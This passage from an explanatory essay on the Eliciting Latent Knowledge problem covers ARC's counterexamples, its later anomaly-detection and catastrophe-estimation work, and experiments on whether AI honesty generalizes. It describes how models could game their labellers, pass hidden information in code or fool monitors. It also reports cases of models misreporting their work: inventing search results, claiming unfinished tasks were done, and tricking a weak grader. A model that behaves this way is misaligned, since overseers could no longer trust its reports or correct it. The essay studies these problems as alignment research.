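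This is a good defence of worst-case research as a way to look for guarantees, but it doesn't show how likely the bad cases are. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find, and accepts that the naive strategy might simply work, even for very capable systems. Its counterexample therefore shows that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it will probably fail.

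### Better labels, penalties and prizes

One response is to get labels from people who know more than the camera shows. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, knowing which of a hundred software flaws the plan had exploited. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating an observer who checks for all hundred flaws, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but perhaps only with great effort, since gradient descent may find a useful model much more easily than anyone can explain it. Christiano and colleagues compared training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. They wanted a solution that adds little to the compute needed to train the AI. Imitative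 generalization tries to close this gap by searching directly for the change to the human's world model that gives the best predictions. In the worst case, though, the mismatch between W and W′ recurs, because the best model has no variable for a diamond or a robber. A person who adopts it can predict the video but can't say whether the diamond is there.

The authors also tried to penalise the human simulator for how it works. Penalties for complexity, or for working with many different predictors, ran into the problems with very large world models and memorised descriptions. A penalty on computing time looked more promising, because the human simulator has to reason through the human's whole model, whereas the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. It fails if the training questions need little reasoning, but the authors could not rule out a dataset that would make it succeed.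 They also considered penalising a reporter that relies on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Their counterexample is a robber who hacks the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the hack has worked, the predictor can infer that the human will believe the diamond is safe, although it has not yet computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter penalised for waiting for the video can therefore do better by answering "safe" early.

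In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming every counterexample that ARC had published so far, and ARC then described a new counterexample for each winning family. Three of the families show how this went:

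- *Make the reporter useful to another AI.* Trainers reward answers that help a second AI to work out the predictor's internal state, since honest answers carry a lot of information about it. A dishonest reporter could pass on the same information in code, through invented details about things that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.
- *Require small changes to have small effects.* A thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers barely change, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Christiano had considered a similar test for the hacked cat video. It breaks down if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because adding the word "not" is a tiny change in the text and a large one in the world.
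- *Train a sequence of reporters.* Trainers start with a simple predictor, for which honest translation may be the easiest policy, and then improve predictor and reporter together in small steps. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers hope for something like this. The method fails if the predictor develops a completely new way of predicting, because the reporter then needs a new translation and human simulation may be the simpler addition.

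Many of ARC's counterexamples assume that human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation. If that is wrong for real networks, the counterexamples are much weaker and the naive strategy is more likely to work.

### What the Alignment Research Center did next

Christiano and colleagues expected to get much further by the end of 2022. Even if they were no closer to a solution, they hoped to understand why the problem is difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

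ARC did not find a solution in that time. By October 2024 it was "no longer pursuing" most of the approaches in the ELK report, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. Since late 2022 it had worked instead on heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts, less strict than proofs, of why a network behaves as it does. ARC hoped to use them for mechanistic anomaly detection, or checking whether a good result came about for the usual reason. In the vault, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. A detector would raise an alarm when the video shows one for some other reason, such as a hacked camera.

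David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he pointed out that some regularities have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is what its training text contains. If an explanation may take such facts as given, it might also take "the model behaves well when asked" as given, which could conceal deception. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes, and to take facts as given only when they concern data from outside the network. It would also prefer the simplest such facts, which counts against "the model always behaves well" because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. This answers Matolcsi's worry about which facts may be taken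 as given, but it gives ARC more to explain.

In November 2025 Eric Neyman described a more concrete goal in *Competing with sampling*. ARC wants to estimate how often a model's outputs would be catastrophic without running it on huge numbers of random inputs. In his example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the combined probability is 10^−18. Random testing would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total. Neyman also noted that a model smarter than the catastrophe detector could fool it. This problem is much closer to the hacked camera example than the estimation problem is, but he mostly left it for other work.

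The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress on the estimation problem. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random parameters more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for such networks. Trained networks are harder because the method needs a description of the structure that training has put into them, and ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the researcher connected with telling a good outcome from a hacked camera, is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. The work closest to ELK is therefore among the least developed parts of the programme.

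When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he described its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first was that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and he thought this was very likely to be true. The second was that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training them, and he gave this less than even odds. He put ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. If the plan was going to fail, he saw a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

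## Does honesty generalize? The optimists' case and the tests so far

The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, but many people in machine learning expect to manage without one. By 2021 Christiano had been discussing alignment with machine-learning researchers for seven years. His impression was that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the loss. The naive strategy depends on this optimism about generalization.

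### Why honesty might be easy to learn

Optimists start from the idea that reporting a belief is the most natural way to answer a question. A network that predicts a merger already has the answer to "Is a merger coming?" To give the answer its owner would give, it must also model what the owner has seen and how the owner reasons. Christiano's argument about reusing a model of humans weakens this point, but nobody has measured how much either method requires in a real network.

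Honest answering is also uniform, because the network translates part of its world model into words whether the question is about stocks, trains or blackmail. Christiano contrasted this with making good decisions, which has no single intended rule. He therefore found it more plausible that honest reporting would generalize than that good decision-making would.

Trainers can also make dishonesty harder. Even if they can't verify an answer, they can reject one that misses the point of the question or contradicts something the model said earlier. Each coherence check rules out some dishonest policies for answering questions. Christiano imagined adding checks until only a few isolated policies could pass them all, so that honesty would only have to be the easiest of those to learn. He thought this picture was too optimistic if taken literally, but honesty is much more likely to be the easiest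 to learn among the policies that pass the checks than among all possible policies.

Some early experiments were encouraging too. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of OpenAI's plan at the time, describes an experiment that compared the flaws a model could detect in its own answers with the flaws it pointed out when asked. A large gap would have meant the model knew about problems it wasn't reporting. The gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models got larger. Researchers then struggled to produce a clear example of hidden knowledge, even with a code dataset made for the purpose.

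Other optimists rely on scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge answers they could not judge alone. An AI might summarise the arguments on both sides of a hard question, or break it into parts that people can check. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* mostly relies on this idea, because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. For example, a machine-learning paper may take over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

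In 2021, a commenter pointed out to Christiano that this plan can still work if honesty fails to generalize, and Christiano agreed. He usually thought in terms of oversight, but he expected it to be inadequate in some cases and wanted a method that would keep working however capable models became. The commenter also questioned how common optimism about generalization was, because the researchers they had met who favoured reinforcement learning more often said they would choose their training targets very carefully. The commenter admitted that they may have interpreted these researchers too charitably.

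### The French experiment

In July 2021 Christiano proposed a way to test the optimists' expectation. Researchers would start with a language model that has learnt to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Such a model must know a lot about French. They would then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer questions in English about French sentences.

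The questions would cover grammar, word meanings, and tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad. Trainers who speak no French could check grammar in a textbook and meanings in a dictionary, but they would have no good way to check tone. After training, bilingual people would grade the model's answers about tone.

| | Grammar | Word meanings | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
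| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained in one version |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Held out for the test |

In the version with plausibility training, the trainers would reject "*en colère* means 'angry'" as an answer about the author's mood, because it only defines a phrase. They would accept a claim that the word *fin* suggests sadness, even though they wouldn't know whether it was true.

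Christiano wanted only three to five categories because he thought the real problem would involve a few large jumps. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On harder questions, careful people make mistakes that a thorough investigation would catch, and on the hardest they never find the right answer. A model would have to stay honest across the jump to the hardest questions without having practised on many similar jumps.

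He gave a strong positive result a probability of about 50%. He expected training on grammar and meanings alone to fail, but thought plausibility training would make success much more likely. The commenter put the probability of a negative result above 80%.

They disagreed mainly about coherence checks. The commenter argued that training for plausible answers produces plausible answers, and that more checks would make the remaining errors harder to spot. Models at every level of accuracy, from completely honest to coherent but often wrong, would fit the training data. The commenter gave training for plausibility less than a 1% chance of working without help from generalization.

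Christiano replied that nobody had really tried it. He said the raters in earlier failures had been careless and would have been careless about coherence too, and that nobody had asked those models several questions about the same text and compared the answers. He also doubted that a model could easily be coherent and often wrong, since staying coherent requires understanding what the words mean to people. The commenter accepted that nobody had made a serious attempt, but still took the many failures of half-hearted attempts as a bad sign.

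Christiano's reply is convincing for models that misinterpret "tone", but less so for the instrumental policy, which interprets the words correctly and gives whatever answers will pass the checks. Even very good checks would not rule out that policy, so whether training produces it or an honest one would again depend on inductive bias.

Another commenter expected the results to be hard to interpret. A model trained directly on tone might give coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and one trained only for coherence might do so 17% of the time. Christiano said he would tentatively call that a negative result, but would want to know whether the gap closed as models got larger.

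### What a test has to show

To tell the two policies apart, an experiment must meet two conditions. The model must have learned the answer, since otherwise a wrong answer may only reflect ignorance. The true answer must also differ from the one a human labeller would give, since otherwise both policies get it right. The French experiment meets the second condition only if the model has evidence that its labellers don't speak French. If it models its labellers as bilingual, it can predict their answers about tone and pass without being honest.

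Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made the difference precise. For a question about some fact *Y*, and in slightly simplified form:

- an honest model gives the value of *Y* that is most probable given what the model observes and believes;
- an "evaluation simulator" gives the value that is most probable given what the evaluator observes.

In their example, engineers label pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training set is right. A model can fit these labels by judging the code or by predicting the engineers, and the two methods give different answers only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice. Friedl and colleagues proved that if a training method doesn't favor some equally capable models over others, perfect labels can't guarantee an honest one. They also proved that if the evaluator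 makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.

The theorem about perfect labels assumes that training is equally likely to produce either of the two kinds of model. Optimists believe that it is more likely to produce the honest kind. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee from feedback alone, but finding out which kind training tends to produce requires experiments.

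### Harder questions with checkable answers

A large group of experiments trains models on easy questions and tests them on hard ones. Early results were promising. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data, according to Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. Their own larger study was less encouraging. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

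P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They then divided each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. The benefits were limited and became smaller as the gap in difficulty grew. Some models ended up worse than they had been before the extra training.

The training method also matters. In one comparison, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 simpler problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every method helped on the complex problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, which the naive strategy uses.

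These studies provide little evidence about honesty, because people can work out the answers to the test questions. A model that predicts a careful human's answers does as well as an honest one, and a model that fails may lack the ability to answer correctly. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were mostly poor guides to how hard questions were for models. This may help the optimists' case, since going from questions people can answer to ones they can't may not be a big jump for a model.

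### Tests where the labeller is wrong

In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of their teachers' errors and copied others, as Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. The results improved when the strong model was first trained on unlabelled data related to the task, which suggests that a model recovers the truth more easily when the relevant concept is already prominent in it. This is useful evidence about training on labels that contain mistakes, though the naive strategy tries to avoid such labels.

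The best result for coherence comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels *D* with a high score

U(*D*) = α · P(*D*) − I(*D*),

where P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. One task was to look at two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and decide which the man was more likely to have written. People were right about 60% of the time. The new method reached 80%, the same as when the researchers gave the model correct labels.

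This meets both conditions reasonably well, since the model could do the task and people often got it wrong. The human labels were also perfectly consistent with one another, so consistency can't explain why the search found better labels. But the experiment does not test the naive strategy, which starts from questions people answer reliably. The human labels available for training were only 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing.

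Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the naive strategy in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and got worse results. In one method, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem. The probe is in effect a tiny reporter, trained on easy questions and tested on harder ones.

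The researchers made the test harder by adding a character to the prompt who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. A probe that followed the character's opinion would be right only half the time. All the existing methods they tested, including the probe and methods that use no labels, did significantly worse on datasets with such distractions. In another test, most methods sorted political statements by political leaning when the researchers wanted them sorted by accuracy. Combining methods helped only partly.

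So a probe trained on easy truths did not reliably pick out truth when someone's opinion was more prominent. The experiment used a fairly small model, with eight billion parameters, that had no chance to reason in writing. The character's opinion was also stated in the prompt, so a probe could follow it without the model working out what anyone would believe. The same mistake might be less common when the human's opinion is harder to infer.

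Harris and colleagues tested a possible remedy on one-digit addition, which their model could almost certainly do. A user offered an answer to a problem, and the model had to classify it as right or wrong. The training rewarded agreement even when the user was wrong, sometimes more than it rewarded a correction. The model also received a description of how easily its evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers described the evaluator as impossible to sway, a description the model had not received during training.

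| Training | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The method worked well in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three, a split that the average doesn't show. Even when it works, the model may still just be predicting what an evaluator would want, with the trainers having described a better evaluator. That could be very useful, but it depends on the model knowing what an evaluator who can't be fooled would approve of, including on questions where no such evaluator exists.

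### Training models to report on themselves

In 2025 several groups began training models to admit their own bad behaviour. An Anthropic team trained models to report honestly about themselves and tested them in five settings unlike the training data. In three of these, researchers had first trained the models to lie about particular facts. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, even though the honesty training was unrelated to those facts.

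This is real generalization, but it seems to need examples where the model would otherwise have lied. In a related experiment, another group trained a model to lie in half of its first replies and then always tell the truth about the first reply in its second. Without the training to lie, the honesty training had almost no effect on later tests, because the model's second replies were already honest. Similarly, a model that already says elephants are larger than mice learns nothing about honesty from training to say so.

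That is a difficulty for the naive strategy, which trains on questions whose answers people already know. A current chat model will usually answer those honestly, so training on more of them may do nothing to stop it lying elsewhere. Christiano's 2021 proposal differed somewhat because it involved a network that was still learning to answer questions at all.

In OpenAI's version, the model does a task and then reports in a separate confession whether it broke OpenAI's safety policy. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes training GPT-5 this way in a quarter of its training episodes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls the method an early proof of concept. Confessions improved somewhat in new situations. But the researchers found no deliberate omissions in the model's confessions from before this training, so the training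 may have made the reports more thorough without making the model more honest.

In a more informative experiment, a model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting text that didn't have the required number of words in each line. The grader caught fewer of these failures as training went on, but the model came to admit them in its confessions every time. This suggests that training can reward misleading answers without making the model's separate reports dishonest. However, the researchers did not repeat the experiment without confession training, and a separate grader scored the confessions. A harder test would use failures that the confession grader can't detect either.

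*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes a similar approach by training an honest persona to review what the main model has done. Most of its measurements come from one model that Anthropic had built to exploit its graders. The persona sometimes wrote an accurate review and then gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict. Anthropic has trained language models to answer questions about their own internal activity and tested them on tasks such as uncovering misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. This is very close to a reporter, but people chose the training questions, and the model could still learn to say what they expect to hear.

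### Two reasons for caution

Christiano gave a warning about his proposed experiment that also applies to the later ones. He worried that pretraining text already contains many honest answers to questions about French and few convincing false ones. A model could be honest about French because it had seen people being honest about it, and that would not help with things nobody knows.

The later experiments have the same weakness, since they use language models pretrained on human writing. Wen and colleagues showed that their method depends on what the model has already learned. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connected good poems with the sun. If a superhuman model had concepts that never appeared in human text, its honest answers might be just as hard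 to find.

Christiano suggested using a system that plays Go or StarCraft and has read nothing about the game. He also described a simpler test in which a network learns the length of the shortest route between two points on a map. Researchers would train it to report distances to points along the route on small maps, then check whether its reports stayed accurate on larger ones. That would remove the help from human text, but it would separate the two policies only if the labeller also made mistakes.

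He also warned that models like GPT-3 were probably too weak to learn the instrumental policy. Good results from them would therefore be weak evidence about stronger models, and bad results might have more ordinary causes than the instrumental policy. The same warning applies to several of the recent experiments, because they used models with seven or eight billion parameters. But he expected simple forms of the policy to appear well before deceptive alignment.

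More capable systems show signs of such behaviour. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 invented a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't verify, and OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks it had not done. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* reports that larger models were not necessarily more honest on a test of more than 1,000 scenarios that separates honesty from accuracy. These cases show models saying things they know to be false, but they don't show whether the models do it by predicting what a human would believe.

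Christiano has argued that researchers can study this kind of gaming in the laboratory and test whether their remedies work before the stakes become very high. The opposing view is that AI systems may change abruptly between the laboratory and real use, so a remedy that works in the laboratory may later fail.
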